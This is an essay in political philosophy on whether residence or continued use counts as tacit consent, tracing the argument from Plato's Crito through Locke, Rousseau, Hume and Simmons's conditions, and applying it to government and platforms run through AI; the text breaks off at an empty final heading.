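# Tacit consent, residence and exit under AI rule that no one can leave

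## What tacit consent is and what it is used to show

Tacit consent is agreement that a person gives by conduct or silence, in a setting where this counts as agreeing. Political philosophers discuss it mostly because of the argument that people agree to a government's rule by staying in its country or using what the country provides. Socrates presents the argument in Plato's *Crito*, and John Locke and Jean-Jacques Rousseau took it up in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Puryear defends it in *Consent by Residence* (2019), though he grants that most political philosophers have given it up.

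Governments and companies now rule partly through AI systems, so the argument can be applied to them too. If staying in a country counts as accepting its government, then perhaps staying, or continuing to log in, also counts as accepting rule through AI, even when no one can escape that rule. Whether this follows depends on what consent is and when we may infer it from behaviour.

### What consent changes

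Consent can make permissible an act that would otherwise be wrong. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) gives the example of an owner's consent, which distinguishes borrowing a thing from stealing it. The borrower and the thief may take it in the same way.

Consent can also create a duty. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, the book behind much of the modern doubt about tacit consent, Simmons (1979) describes a person who consents as giving someone else a special right to act where only the consenter was free to act, and as taking on an obligation not to interfere when the other person uses that right. A woman who lets a friend handle her finances has no complaint when the friend moves her money, and she ought not to block the transfer. Consent in this strict sense is given chiefly to permit someone else's conduct, whereas a promise concerns the promiser's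 own conduct and is made chiefly to take on a duty.

Philosophers wanted to base government on consent because nobody can consent by inheritance or by accident, so a duty that rests on consent falls only on people who chose it. Simmons concludes that even someone born in a perfectly run state remains free to decline membership. On this view, good government is no substitute for agreement. Likewise, if an AI system decided every case quickly and correctly, its accuracy might be a reason to agree to it, but would not show that anybody had agreed.

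### Express, tacit and hypothetical consent

Express consent is agreement that a person gives in words or by a recognised formal act, such as an oath. New citizens who swear allegiance give it, but most other people never do, and few ever have occasion to. As Simmons reconstructs the history, this was a problem for the classical theorists, because they held that a legitimate government needs the consent of all its citizens, so a single holdout could make a government illegitimate. Treating residence as consent solved the problem, because everyone who lives in a country would then count as consenting to its government. But people live under tyrannies too, so residence would also show that the subjects of every state on earth have agreed to its rule.

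Tacit consent is nonetheless a real thing, and common outside politics. Simmons describes a board meeting at which the chairman announces that the next session will move to Tuesday at eight, asks for objections and hears none. The members have agreed, just as they would have by calling out "aye". The word "tacit" refers to the manner of their agreement and has no bearing on its strength. Conduct can serve as well as silence. Puryear once entered a port terminal in Barbados under a sign announcing that entry counted as consent to a search, and he thinks that he consented by walking in. Take away the call for objections, or the sign, and the silence and the walking no longer mean anything of the kind. (In 1979 Simmons confined tacit consent to silence and inactivity. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998), an entry by the same author, admits actions too, and the wider usage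 suits AI better, since using a service is an action.)

Hypothetical consent is agreement that a person has not given but would give under some stated condition. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious accident victim reasonably relies on what the patient would agree to if able, but hypothetical consent does not extend far beyond such cases. Simmons, in *Political Obligation and Authority*, imagines someone who would gladly have bought a property last year had he known it was for sale, and who plainly owes nothing for it now. Simmons thinks that theorists who ask what ideally rational people would accept are really assessing the merits of the arrangement. That assessment may still matter. Cynthia Stark, in a 2000 article listed in the references of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political legitimacy* (2010), argues that hypothetical consent can generate legitimacy, although it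 cannot generate political obligation. But someone who claims that citizens would have welcomed an automated welfare office, had anyone explained it to them, is praising the office without showing that they agreed to it.

### Legitimacy and political obligation

Stark's position makes sense only if legitimacy and political obligation are different things. Legitimacy is a ruler's moral right to rule, as distinct from its power to do so. Political obligation is a moral duty to obey a government's laws because they are its laws. Obeying the law against murder need not involve any political obligation, since everyone would have a duty not to murder even if no law forbade it. Stopping at a red light on an empty road only because the law requires it is closer to a case of political obligation.

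Simmons treats a state's authority and its subjects' obligation as partly the same relation, because the state's right that its subjects obey is their duty to obey. He thinks a mere right to use coercion is too little to make a state legitimate, since zookeepers might have that right over their animals and states claim much more. Others do separate authority from obligation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* records the question as open. Puryear holds that consenting gives a state authority, that promising gives the citizen an obligation, and that continued residence does both. A critic could accept that residence gives the state authority but deny that it creates an obligation. Perhaps people who stay have permitted a tax office to audit them by algorithm without promising to help it.

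### Consent as an act, approval as an attitude

Consent, in the sense that can bind anyone, is an act a person performs on some occasion, while approval is a state of mind. Simmons blames confusion between the two for many of the mistakes in this literature since Locke.

A person can give either approval or consent without the other. Someone may admire the government and hang its flag from the balcony without ever having done anything that counts as agreeing to its authority. Puryear describes a man at a crime scene who tells the police they may search his home, hoping to look innocent but intending to turn them away at the door. He has consented to a search he does not want. Simmons uses the same distinction to answer a popular objection to consent by residence, that outlaws and spies live in countries whose governments they are fighting and it would be ludicrous to say they consent. He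 replies that the idea that they approve is what sounds ludicrous. They might still have consented, and their hostility would not cancel their consent.

Approval is much more common than consent, but Simmons argues that it cannot take consent's place as the basis of legitimacy, because a state could then increase its legitimacy by misleading or indoctrinating its subjects. AI makes this worry more serious. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) notes that machine learning now shapes both the information ecosystem and vital government functions. A ruler who controlled such systems might manufacture approval and then cite it as proof of legitimacy. The same essay defines legitimacy as a widespread belief that power is being exercised rightfully. Such a belief keeps a government stable, and the essay is right that compliance without it relies on surveillance and threats, but the belief can be false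 even when it is widespread.

Song, in *Legitimacy as Affirmation*, disagrees with most philosophers in arguing that citizens who affirm their state in effect license it to coerce them. But Song distinguishes affirmation from consent, and people who merely remain may affirm nothing, so the argument gives little support to anyone reasoning from residence. Puryear claims only that most residents of liberal democracies want to live where they live, not that they willingly accept the state's authority.

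### The inference from staying

Suppose a government says that a resident agreed to its power by staying. Five claims must be true for her staying to count as agreement to that power.

1. Staying counts as a sign of agreement.
2. She knows that it does.
3. Refusing is possible: there is something she could do that would count as not agreeing.
4. Refusing would not ruin her.
5. Her consent covers the power that the ruler now exercises.

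The board meeting shows why each link is needed. The members' silence would prove nothing if the chairman had never asked for objections, and a member who slept through the question would not have agreed to anything. Their silence also wouldn't show agreement if the chairman had closed the meeting before anybody could speak. Simmons adds a version in which objectors face dismissal and prison, so members stay silent only out of prudence. A chairman who cited the silence about Tuesday as authority to cut the members' pay would be claiming consent they never gave.

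In politics, the usual way to refuse consent is exit, which means leaving a country, organisation or service, or ceasing to use it. Exit supports the argument only when it leads to a reasonable alternative, an option that a person could take without losing what a decent life needs. Philosophers have disputed this step more than any other since David Hume compared the poor resident to a man who wakes aboard a ship at sea. They also disagree about how strict the argument's conditions should be. Puryear holds that it is enough if the resident should have known what her staying meant, and that a person who wants to stay can stay freely even if she is unable to leave.

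The last link gets less attention, and AI makes it harder to establish. A resident who accepted a state in which officials read her file has not obviously accepted a system that later scores it. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) points out that nobody can consent to an automated decision system without being aware of it. Even clearly given consent cannot cover everything. The Routledge entry observes that most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave.

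The inference fails if any one link fails, because each is necessary. It fails for someone who has nowhere to go, however well publicised the convention is. Small failures also add up, which matters because theorists want an account of political obligation that covers most citizens. If each link fails for one resident in ten, the inference still works for 90 per cent of the population when it is the same tenth each time, but for only half when each link fails for a different tenth. In *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, Davis (2017) offers a gentler reading, on which tacit consent is a reasonable but rebuttable presumption of actual consent. The failure of a link would then rebut that presumption.

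A ruler whose argument from tacit consent fails may have other arguments. Some philosophers hold that people who accept the benefits of a cooperative scheme owe it their fair share of the burdens, whether or not they consented. This theory also has trouble with unavoidable goods. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* notes that people receive most of what a state provides without having accepted it. Fairness is also a different ground from consent, so evidence that people owe a fair share does not show that they consented, or the reverse.

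### Rule through AI, in three settings

AI-mediated rule is rule in which AI systems make, apply or enforce the decisions that bind people, whoever controls those systems. Examples include a ministry that lets a model refuse benefit claims and a company whose software suspends accounts. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) predicted that "AI rule" would increase over the coming decade. How well the five links hold depends on how such rule is arranged, and three settings cover the range of arrangements.

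Setting A has many states, each governing partly through AI. Residents can in principle move from one to another, or look for a part of public life that still runs without algorithms. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* gives the example of parents who want a public school that does not use algorithmic admissions. Such a school may exist but be too far away to attend. Well-off families can manage the distance more easily than poor ones, so a consent standard tends to leave marginalised people under the systems that fail that standard.

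Setting B has several AI providers whose services are hard to live without. Large digital platforms are the nearest existing case. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that platforms exercise governing functions over "users" who never authorised them and cannot meaningfully shape them. Seth Lazar's *Lecture I* (2024), a study of what he calls the Algorithmic City, argues that leaving all platforms at once is too great a sacrifice for most people for their staying to mean consent. Any consent would therefore have to rest on the chance to switch to another provider that supports the same social relations. He adds that a choice between two awful regimes gives neither of them authority.

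Setting C is a hypothetical single global regime run through AI. Its rule would be inescapable, meaning that a person could not avoid it by moving elsewhere or by refusing to use a service. Simmons points out that people already have no real alternative to living in some state, so part of the problem already exists. But states differ, and people sometimes leave a worse one for a better one. Under C, a person who moved would still have the same ruler.

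## Locke's argument that living in a country is consent

### Socrates and the Laws of Athens

In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates is in prison awaiting execution, and his friend Crito urges him to escape. Socrates refuses, and explains why by imagining the Laws of Athens questioning him. They make three complaints against a man who runs away: they are like parents to him, since his father and mother married under them; they saw to his education; and he agreed to obey them.

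Only the complaint about the agreement rests on consent. The Laws tell Socrates that any Athenian who has come of age and seen how the city works may move to a colony or another city and take his property with him. They say that anyone who stays after seeing how the city administers justice has entered "an implied contract" to do what they command, unless he can persuade them that they are wrong.

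The Laws then argue that the contract was fair. Nobody rushed, forced or deceived Socrates into it. He had seventy years to leave, and he could have gone to Sparta or Crete, whose governments he often praised. Yet he went abroad only on military service and once for the games at the Isthmus, and he had his children in Athens. Even at his trial he could have proposed banishment as his penalty, but he claimed to prefer death.

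This is a good case for tacit consent, but only for Socrates. The Laws themselves say that he acknowledged the agreement more than any other Athenian, and most of their evidence would be missing for a poor man who had never thought about Crete. They also tease him that the lame and the blind were no more stationary than he was. This comparison weakens their argument. Socrates's staying is evidence of consent because he could have left, whereas a lame man who never leaves Athens may detest it. Someone who knew only that both men had stayed could not tell which of them was content.

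By the time Crito visits, Socrates can no longer leave with the city's permission. The Laws admit that the state would have let him go at the trial but won't now, and they warn that well-governed cities nearby, such as Thebes and Megara, would receive a fugitive as an enemy. They evidently think that a chance to leave can support an agreement even after the chance has passed. That seems right for someone who had the chance, but the argument wouldn't apply to an Athenian who grew up after the city had stopped letting people leave.

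### Fathers, children and land

Locke could hardly argue that a state has a parent's claim on its people, because he wrote the *Second Treatise of Government* against Sir Robert Filmer, who derived the power of kings from Adam's power as a father. Defenders of inherited subjection argued that everyone is born under some government and that nobody is therefore free to set up a new one. Locke replies in section 113 that if birth settled allegiance, there could be only one lawful ruler in the world, and his opponents would have to say who it was. He adds in section 115 that the world contains many states because people have so often left the government they were born under and founded another elsewhere.

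In section 116, Locke argues that a man's promise binds him but not his children, because a grown son is as free as his father was. He thinks governments concede this, and in section 118 he gives the example of a child born in France to English parents. The king of England cannot claim the child, who would need permission to enjoy English privileges. The king of France does not claim the child either, since he lets the father take it home. Nobody would call the child a traitor for later leaving France, or even for fighting against it. Locke concludes that a child is born subject to no government. Children are in their father's care until they are old enough to decide which political society to join.

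Few people remember consenting to their government. Locke's explanation, in section 117, is that people consent one at a time as they come of age, so nobody notices and everyone concludes that they are subjects by nature. This is awkward for a consent theorist, because if a woman turns twenty-one without noticing that she has agreed to anything, it is natural to doubt that she has. The silent members at Simmons's board meeting, by contrast, knew that the chairman had asked for objections.

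Locke's best evidence that people have consented is inherited land. A father cannot bind his son, but he can attach a condition to the land he leaves him. States do not let anyone break up their territory, so a son who wants the farm must accept the government his father lived under. He may refuse, but then he gives up the farm.

In section 117, Locke says an heir must become a member of the society to inherit land. In section 120, he requires only that anyone who acquires land, whether by inheritance, purchase or permission, submit to the government that has jurisdiction over it. Russell shows in *Locke on Express and Tacit Consent* (1986) that this difference is serious, because Locke goes on to say that members may not leave. If heirs had to become members, a man who inherited a farm would have to stay for life, while a neighbour who had bought his farm could sell it and leave. Russell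 recommends dropping the membership requirement, because Locke wanted to stop heirs from seceding with their land and submission is enough to do that.

### From a farm to the highway

In section 119, Locke says everyone agrees that express consent makes a person a subject. The difficulty, he says, is deciding what counts as tacit consent and how far it binds. He answers that anyone who possesses or enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents, and must obey its laws during that enjoyment as fully as anyone else under it. Owning land counts, as do "a lodging only for a week" and "barely travelling freely on the highway". In effect, Locke says, being within the territory is enough.

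Locke explains in section 120 why holding land counts as consent. He argues that people form a political society largely to secure their property, so it would be contradictory to put their property under the society's protection while keeping their land outside its jurisdiction. The founders therefore submit their land to the government along with themselves, and anyone who holds the land later takes it on the condition that they submit too.

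Russell calls landownership Locke's paradigm of tacit consent, correcting Geraint Parry, who had claimed that Locke's only examples were foreigners visiting or settling in a country. It is also Locke's most convincing example. A buyer of land gets a title the state will defend, generally knows which state that is, and can buy elsewhere or not at all. By contrast, the traveller on the highway has only walked along it, with no sign like the one at the port terminal in Barbados stating what walking in would mean for Puryear.

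Samuel Pufendorf, whose treatise on natural law Locke thought the best book of its kind, had set a stricter test for tacit consent. He allowed that circumstances can show consent without words. But in a passage Russell quotes, he required that they point to consent on every side, because it would be hard on a man to bind him on "any little hint or symptom of agreement". Traveling on a road, which Locke counted as consent, seems to be only a little hint.

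### When submission ends, and where the leaver goes

Locke makes tacit consent easy to end as well as to give. In section 121, he says that the obligation it creates "begins and ends with the enjoyment".

Locke argues that people who have never sworn allegiance to a country can still consent to its laws by owning land there, lodging there or travelling through it. A woman who inherits a farm agrees that it will remain under the country's government and that she will obey the laws while she lives on it and enjoys it. If she sells the farm, the government keeps its jurisdiction over it, but her duty as its owner ends. If she moved abroad and lived off the rent, she would be enjoying the land without dwelling on it, and Locke does not say what duty she would then have. A man who takes a room for a week has no land to submit, so he agrees only to obey the laws while he is in the country. A traveller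 passing through agrees to the same, and her duty ends when she crosses the border.

For Locke, the landowner, the lodger and the traveller all owe the same obedience while they are in the country, even though the traveller is only passing through. To stop consenting, the traveller would need another route and the lodger another place to spend the week, but the landowner would lose her home and her livelihood. Locke attaches no importance to this difference. Hume later used it against him, with the example of a peasant too poor to emigrate.

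Suppose the landowner wants to stop consenting altogether. She sells the farm and rents a room while she packs, then gives up the room and sets off for the coast. She is still consenting, first as a lodger and then as a traveller, because being in the territory is enough for tacit consent. Her consent ends only when she leaves the country, and to leave she needs somewhere else to go.

Locke says that a tacit consenter who has given up her land may join another commonwealth, or agree with others to begin a new one *in vacuis locis* (in empty places), anywhere in the world that they can find "free and unpossessed". If she goes to another commonwealth, she exchanges one government for another, because using its roads and lodgings counts as tacit consent, as it did in the old one. She also needs its permission to join, just as the child born in France needed leave to enjoy the privileges of England,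 and her right to leave one country does not oblige any other to take her in. She would be free of every government she had not helped to make only on unoccupied land, where nobody could turn her away.

For living in a country to count as the landowner's consent, she must be free to leave and have somewhere else to go. Section 121 can be read as listing destinations only to illustrate what people may do once their obligation has ended, without making them a condition of consent. But Locke begins section 119 from the premise that only a person's own consent can subject her to any earthly power, and everyone has to be somewhere. If the landowner had nowhere else to go, she would "consent" just by being alive. She would then be a subject from birth, as Filmer thought everyone was, and Locke spends sections 113 to 118 denying that anyone is. Puryear's view that people who want to stay can stay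 freely even when they can't leave might rescue the argument for her contented neighbours, but not for her.

Locke could assume that people who left a country had somewhere else to go. Elsewhere in the treatise he describes America as having too few inhabitants for its size, and he imagines a Swiss and an Indian bargaining in its woods in the state of nature, the condition of people who have no common government. But he also says the peoples of America had kings and councils, so even by his own account it is doubtful how much of their land was unpossessed rather than thinly settled. He also knew that space could run out. In section 115 he writes that little commonwealths multiplied "as long as there was room enough", until the stronger swallowed the weaker, and that the great states then broke up again. If one of them had taken over everything and held together, anyone who left would have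 arrived under the same ruler.

### Members and visitors

Locke says in section 122 that submitting to a country's laws and living quietly under its protection does not make anyone a member of it. He compares the resident to a guest who stays with a family because it suits him and follows the rules of the house while he is there. Foreigners can live this way under a government all their lives, with as strong a duty to obey as anyone else, and never become members. Only an express promise makes someone a member, and a person who has made it can never give up his membership unless the government dissolves or some public act cuts him off. So in Locke's theory, the right to leave belongs to people who have not made that promise.

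Most English people in Locke's day had presumably never expressly consented to join their society. Russell thinks that on Locke's account such natives have the same standing as resident aliens, with a duty to obey the law and a right to emigrate. John Dunn had read Locke differently. He counted natives who stay in England as members, and suggested that their express consent might consist in a settled disposition to identify themselves with the society. Russell objects that this blurs the line between express and tacit consent. He adds that, on Dunn's reading, a native who failed to emigrate on coming of age would lose the right to do so. That would be a serious drawback, since staying could then count as consent only for the short time in which a young person was free to leave.

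If Russell is right, Locke's tacit consent justifies much less than later defenders of the state have hoped. It explains why someone passing through a country should obey its laws, but not how the country came to have a legitimate government. Locke says in section 15 that all people remain in the state of nature until they consent to become members of some political society. Residents who have consented only tacitly would apparently still be in the state of nature, even if they live under a government. Other people must have formed the commonwealth, and Locke is vague about who does so now. Dunn had in mind the people whom the English state required to take an oath of allegiance, which Russell finds plausible. Davis suggests instead that people enter political society chiefly by seeking to vote. On that view, a great many people in a modern democracy would be members, but those who never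 try to vote would not.

According to Layman's *John Locke's Republicanism* (2014), however, most scholars take Locke to hold that nobody can have political obligations, and no government can be legitimate, without consent. Because express consent is so rare, obligation and legitimacy would then have to rest mostly on tacit consent. Locke's chapter initially supports this reading but later raises problems for it. In *"Denisons" and "Aliens"* (2012), Simmons observes that Locke begins with an apparently simple theory, that people lose their natural liberty only by consenting to enter a body politic, but that tacit consent complicates it considerably.

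Section 9, an earlier passage, gives Russell some support. Locke says there that a country's laws do not reach foreigners. The lawmakers of England, France or Holland have no authority over an Indian, and they can punish a foreigner's crime only by the natural right everyone has to punish wrongdoing. In section 119, however, a foreigner submits to the laws by using the road. Locke can hold both views if he means that legislation binds foreigners only when they consent to it. Tacit consent would then explain only a visitor's duty, which is a modest and rather sensible use of the idea. But on that reading most people spend their lives obeying a state they do not belong to.

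### Why the sign is so easy to give

Locke had ruled out birth as a source of political duty, and few people swore oaths, so he needed a sign of consent that nearly everyone gives. Being in the territory is one. If this creates only a visitor's duty, which ends when the visit does, the low standard for consent may not seem so bad, because someone who can leave tomorrow has little at stake.

Locke may also have found unnoticed consent less strange than modern readers do. Kildow, in *Legitimating tacit consent in John Locke's political theory*, grants that tacit consent seems to contradict the demand for express consent that Locke makes in the same sections, but points out that it underpins language and social customs in Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. People do adopt a word's usage without deciding to. But people can be imprisoned for breaking a law and not for misusing a word,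 so a standard of consent that is adequate for language may be too low for government.

Layman presents a dilemma. If consent must be informed and fully voluntary, hardly anyone has consented, and almost all governments rule by mere force. If constrained or ill-informed conduct counts as consent, plenty of people have consented, but it is hard to see why such consent should bind them. Layman finds both views of consent in Locke. Locke writes of free people who each consent on coming of age, but also, in sections 75 and 76, of early families in which children gave their father political power by a "scarce avoidable consent" and fathers became kings by an "insensible" change. Jeremy Waldron has tried to reconcile the two by arguing that each of those children acted deliberately without foreseeing where the act would lead. Layman replies that this strains the text, since Locke applies "scarce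 avoidable" to the consent itself.

Layman argues that Locke has a better idea of political consent than residence, which is that people consent by taking part in government on terms that keep its power from being arbitrary. In an example borrowed from Hume, two men rowing a boat together are cooperating willingly even if they never discussed it, and there is no separate moment at which they agreed to row. This account doesn't need a moment of agreement, but it also means that staying in a country isn't enough to show consent, since a person can live there without taking part in government, as a passenger can sit in the boat without rowing.

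Even if living in a country counts as consent, Locke limits what a person can consent to. He argues in section 135 that nobody can transfer more power than he has, and since nobody has arbitrary power even over his own life, nobody can give a government arbitrary power over him. Rulers must therefore govern by published, standing laws, so that people can know their duty. A lodger who accepts the country's laws for a week has not accepted whatever decrees an official may invent during his stay. By the same reasoning, he has not accepted an automated system that penalises him under unpublished rules.

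### Rousseau and the free state

Rousseau discusses residence in *Voting*, the second chapter of book IV of *The Social Contract*. He says that only one law, the compact that founds the state, needs everybody's agreement. People who oppose the compact when others make it do not invalidate it but remain outside it, as "foreigners among citizens". Once the state exists, "residence constitutes consent", and anyone who lives in its territory submits to the sovereign, which for Rousseau means the citizens acting as a body. The majority then binds everyone else. A citizen consents to all the laws, including those he voted against and those that punish him for breaking them.

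Residence therefore commits people to far more in Rousseau than in Locke. Locke's lodger owes obedience for a week and remains an outsider, while Rousseau's resident accepts the founding compact and, through it, every law the majority passes. Rousseau adds that this works only while the majority still expresses the general will, the citizens' shared will for the common good. Layman interprets Rousseau's idea of consent as a continuing relationship in which people put that shared will before their private interests. On this interpretation, someone soldiers had dragged into the territory might be under the community's power without any part in its will.

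Rousseau says in a footnote that residence shows consent only in a free state. In other states, he says, "family, goods, lack of a refuge, necessity, or violence" may keep a man in a country against his will, and then his living there does not by itself show that he consents to the contract "or to its violation". The last phrase covers a case that Locke's sections on tacit consent leave out, in which a resident accepted the original terms and stays after the rulers have broken them.

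Of the obstacles on Rousseau's list, violence prevents people from leaving, while family, goods and necessity make leaving hard but possible. Lack of a refuge means that they have nowhere to go, a possibility that Locke's appeal to empty places was meant to rule out. Rousseau also makes an exception to the right to leave. In another note he says that someone who goes abroad to avoid serving his country when it needs him is a deserter, whom the state may punish, so staying during a war is weaker evidence of consent than staying in peacetime.

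The weak point of the footnote is the word "elsewhere". Rousseau writes as if these obstacles held people only in countries that are not free, but a daughter nursing her father cannot leave a republic any more easily than a tyranny. Her staying shows that she cares about her father, whoever governs them. This is true even if a free state is not to blame for ties it did not create, as Rousseau perhaps thought. A free state can do even less about the lack of a refuge, because however good its constitution, its residents have nowhere to go if no other country will admit them.

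## Hume's objection and the conditions for valid tacit consent

Locke and Rousseau held that people who are free to leave a country agree to its government by staying. Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that hardly anyone has ever been able to agree in this way.

Hume calls consent "the best and most sacred" foundation a government can have. People are nearly equal in strength, he says, so at the very beginning only their own agreement could have put many of them under one chief. He complains only that consent is rare, since almost every government on record began in conquest or usurpation. Even at the Revolution of 1688, a majority among seven hundred people changed the succession for nearly ten million.

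Someone who thinks residence amounts to consent can accept all this history, because a government that began in conquest might still win the consent of people who later chose to live under it. Hume therefore needs separate arguments about what residents believe, whether they can afford to leave and whether their ruler lets them.

### Belief, poverty and the closed border

Hume says that someone can agree to a thing by implication only if he "imagines, that the matter depends on his choice". People born under an established government think they owe it allegiance by birth, much as they owe duties to their parents, so they don't imagine that they have a choice. Locke argued that birth creates no such allegiance, but even if he is right, a man who pays his taxes because he thinks he was born owing them has not agreed to pay them.

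Puryear answers with a case that Simmons accepts: a diner who inexcusably fails to realise that restaurants charge for food must still pay for his meal. Puryear thinks educated residents are in the same position, because they know that visiting a foreign country puts them under its laws and so ought to see that staying at home means the same thing. But a tourist can know that the local police will arrest her for breaking the law without thinking she has agreed to anything, and she may think the same about the police at home. The diner has less excuse because restaurants and their customers all treat an order as a promise to pay, whereas the princes Hume describes claimed their subjects by conquest or succession, without asking for their consent.

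A state could at least remedy its citizens' ignorance by telling them that it treats continued residence as approval, as Dietrich (2014) suggests in *Consent as the Foundation of Political Authority*. But this announcement would not help the people in Hume's most famous passage.

Hume argues that a poor peasant or artisan is not free to leave his country, because he knows no foreign language or customs and lives from day to day on small wages. Saying otherwise, according to Hume, is like saying that a man consents to a captain's rule by staying on a ship, even though he was carried aboard asleep and would drown in the ocean if he left.

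The example depends both on how the man came aboard and on what would happen to him if he left. Passengers who bought a ticket cannot leave in mid-ocean either, but they accepted the captain's authority at the dock. If the sleeper had woken while the ship was in port, understood where it was going and stayed for the voyage, it would be fair to say he had agreed to it. Hume's man had no chance to refuse at the start and has none now. The peasant is in much the same position, although emigrating would be more likely to ruin him than to kill him.

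Hume's passage does not show that nobody consents by staying, since a merchant with savings and good French could have left the Britain of his day. But consent theorists want to explain why people in general owe obedience, and an explanation that covers merchants but not peasants leaves out a great many people.

Hume then considers a prince who forbids his subjects to leave. Under Tiberius, the Romans treated a knight's attempt to flee to the Parthians as a crime, and the old Muscovites prohibited all travel on pain of death. Hume thinks that a prince who saw his country emptying would be wise and just to ban people from leaving. The ban would take away his subjects' choice, but they would still owe him allegiance, so their allegiance cannot have come from that choice.

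Many readers today would say that a government loses its claim to people's obedience when it locks them in. A consent theorist can agree, as Rousseau in effect did when he listed violence among the things that stop residence from showing consent. Theorists who agree can keep their theory, but they concede that nobody consents by living behind a closed border.

Another of Hume's cases shows how little an observer can learn from residence. A usurper keeps such strict discipline that for ten or twelve years nobody murmurs against him. Then the old prince returns with an army and the people receive him with joy. They lived quietly under both rulers, so if living there was consent, they consented equally to the ruler they hated and the one they welcomed.

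### The foreigner who settles, and Hume's own ground for allegiance

Hume thinks the truest tacit consent is that of a foreigner who settles in a country after learning about its prince, government and laws. Such a settler knows what he is accepting and could have stayed at home. Hume adds that people expect and depend on the foreigner's allegiance less than a native's, which would be odd if allegiance came from consent. But the loyalty people expect from someone may differ from his duty. A bank might trust a borrower's brother more than the borrower, even though only the borrower owes it money.

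Hume says that a prince would still claim subjects who left to settle an uninhabited region. Locke had said in section 121 that people could found a new commonwealth in such a place, but if Hume is right, their old ruler would not recognise its independence.

If most natives have not consented, Hume needs another reason for them to obey. He thinks some moral duties, such as loving one's children and pitying the unfortunate, come from instinct. People accept others only after seeing what society requires, including respecting property, keeping promises and obeying the government. They have a duty to obey because society cannot survive without magistrates, and magistrates have no authority unless people obey them. Hume then asks consent theorists why we must keep our word. He thinks the only good answer is that people could not trade or live together otherwise. That answer also supports obedience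 directly, so basing allegiance on a promise adds an unnecessary step.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that government needs an explanation but promises do not. It is weaker against someone who accepts that both duties serve society but thinks that they bind different people. Paying rent and respecting other people's property both help society, but only tenants owe rent. Hume observed in his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* that a small society can do without government but not without promises, so the two duties evidently serve different needs. Society's need for government may explain why obedience matters without settling who owes it. Dietrich similarly argues that an interest can give a person a reason to take on an obligation but does not by itself create the obligation. He adds that an anarchist will deny having the interest.

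According to Pomona College's teaching notes *Locke and Hume on consent*, Hume might explain why subjects should obey the state but offers no deep explanation of who has the right to rule it. In the essay he gives weight to long possession of power and, in doubtful cases, to present possession. A usurper who kept order for long enough could therefore acquire a claim to rule. Hume's account would support obedience just as well in a country no one can leave, because the need for order is the same there.

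### Simmons's five conditions

Hume gives examples of missing choices but no general test of when silence counts as consent. Simmons provides one, working from the board meeting that the chairman moves to Tuesday. He requires that:

1. the situation clearly calls for consent or refusal, and the person is aware of this;
2. there is a definite and reasonable period for objecting, and the person knows how to object;
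3. the person can tell when that period ends;
4. the means of objecting are reasonable and reasonably easy to perform;
5. objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for the person.

Conditions 1 to 3 rule out misunderstandings. A member who does not know that he may object, or thinks he can object tomorrow, has not agreed to the new time. At the meeting Simmons describes, everyone hears the chairman ask for objections, and the deadline for answering is informal but clear enough.

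Conditions 4 and 5 ensure that members could have objected. If the board's traditions required an objector to turn a perfect back handspring, most members would stay silent because they couldn't do one. If the chairman asked objectors to cut off an arm, or to resign and forfeit their benefits, silence would show only that members wanted to keep their arms or their jobs. But Simmons does not think every difficulty or bad consequence invalidates consent. Members who stayed silent because they were nervous about talking to the chairman, or afraid that he would refuse them a lift to the station, would still have consented. He admits that he cannot say exactly which obstacles are serious enough to invalidate consent.

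In most modern states, residence fails these conditions even for people who can afford to leave. No official asks young adults whether they accept the government, sets a date for their answer or tells them that they can refuse by leaving. The Laws in the *Crito* claim to offer this choice openly to every Athenian, and Simmons asks whether a modern state could do the same.

A government might write to each resident on their eighteenth birthday. The letter would explain that anyone still living in the country a year later will have accepted the government's authority, and would offer to pay the fare of anyone who preferred to leave. This would satisfy conditions 1 to 3, and the fare would help Hume's peasant. Joseph Tussman, a consent theorist whom Simmons quotes, thought such a clear choice would be enough, because people who call it involuntary are confusing inconvenience with necessity.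 Simmons disagrees, because most people treasure home, family and friends above everything, and nobody can pack those "on the boat with one's books and television set". Leaving may well be a small disaster for most people, and if so, no procedure could make residence a sign of consent.

Simmons also explains why residence looked like consent to Locke. Someone who joins a baseball game may be bound by the umpire's decisions without agreeing to them, perhaps because it would be unfair to enjoy the game and ignore the umpire. Locke saw that enjoying a country's roads and police might create a duty in the same way, and he called the enjoyment consent. If Simmons is right, a duty like this could survive Hume's objection, but it would rest on fairness or gratitude rather than consent.

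### How much refusing may cost

Simmons's point about home and family can seem to make too many choices involuntary. A woman in Leeds who turns down a job in Toronto to stay near her parents has chosen freely, even though going would have meant giving up what she values most. So losing one's family cannot be enough to make staying involuntary.

But when leaving would mean a great loss, a choice to stay can be free and still be poor evidence of consent. The woman in Leeds would have stayed under almost any government because of her parents, so her staying isn't evidence of whether she accepts this one's authority. Only a grave threat would make her choice unfree, but an ordinary attachment is enough to prevent us from inferring consent from it.

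Teaching notes from Pomona College compare the ship with a passage in the *Treatise*, where Hume says that a dangerously wounded man who promises to pay a surgeon is bound to pay. The patient's alternative is death, just as it is for the man on the ship, yet Hume thinks that only the patient has bound himself. One difference is that the patient spoke, so nobody has to infer his consent from his behavior. The man on the ship has said nothing, and his wish not to drown fully explains why he is still aboard. An express promise can therefore be binding even when the consequences of refusing are so bad that silence would not be evidence of consent.

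Hume himself explains the surgeon differently. He thinks that force is not essentially different from any other motive of hope or fear, and that we hold people to promises made to surgeons but not to robbers because it serves the public interest. According to the Pomona College notes, surgeons will treat the injured if they can count on payment, while a rule that made people pay muggers would encourage mugging. If he is right, whether staying in a country binds people depends on whether it is useful to treat it as binding. Usefulness alone would then explain the obligation, as it does in Hume's own account of allegiance, and consent would play no part.

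### Whether it matters who imposes the cost

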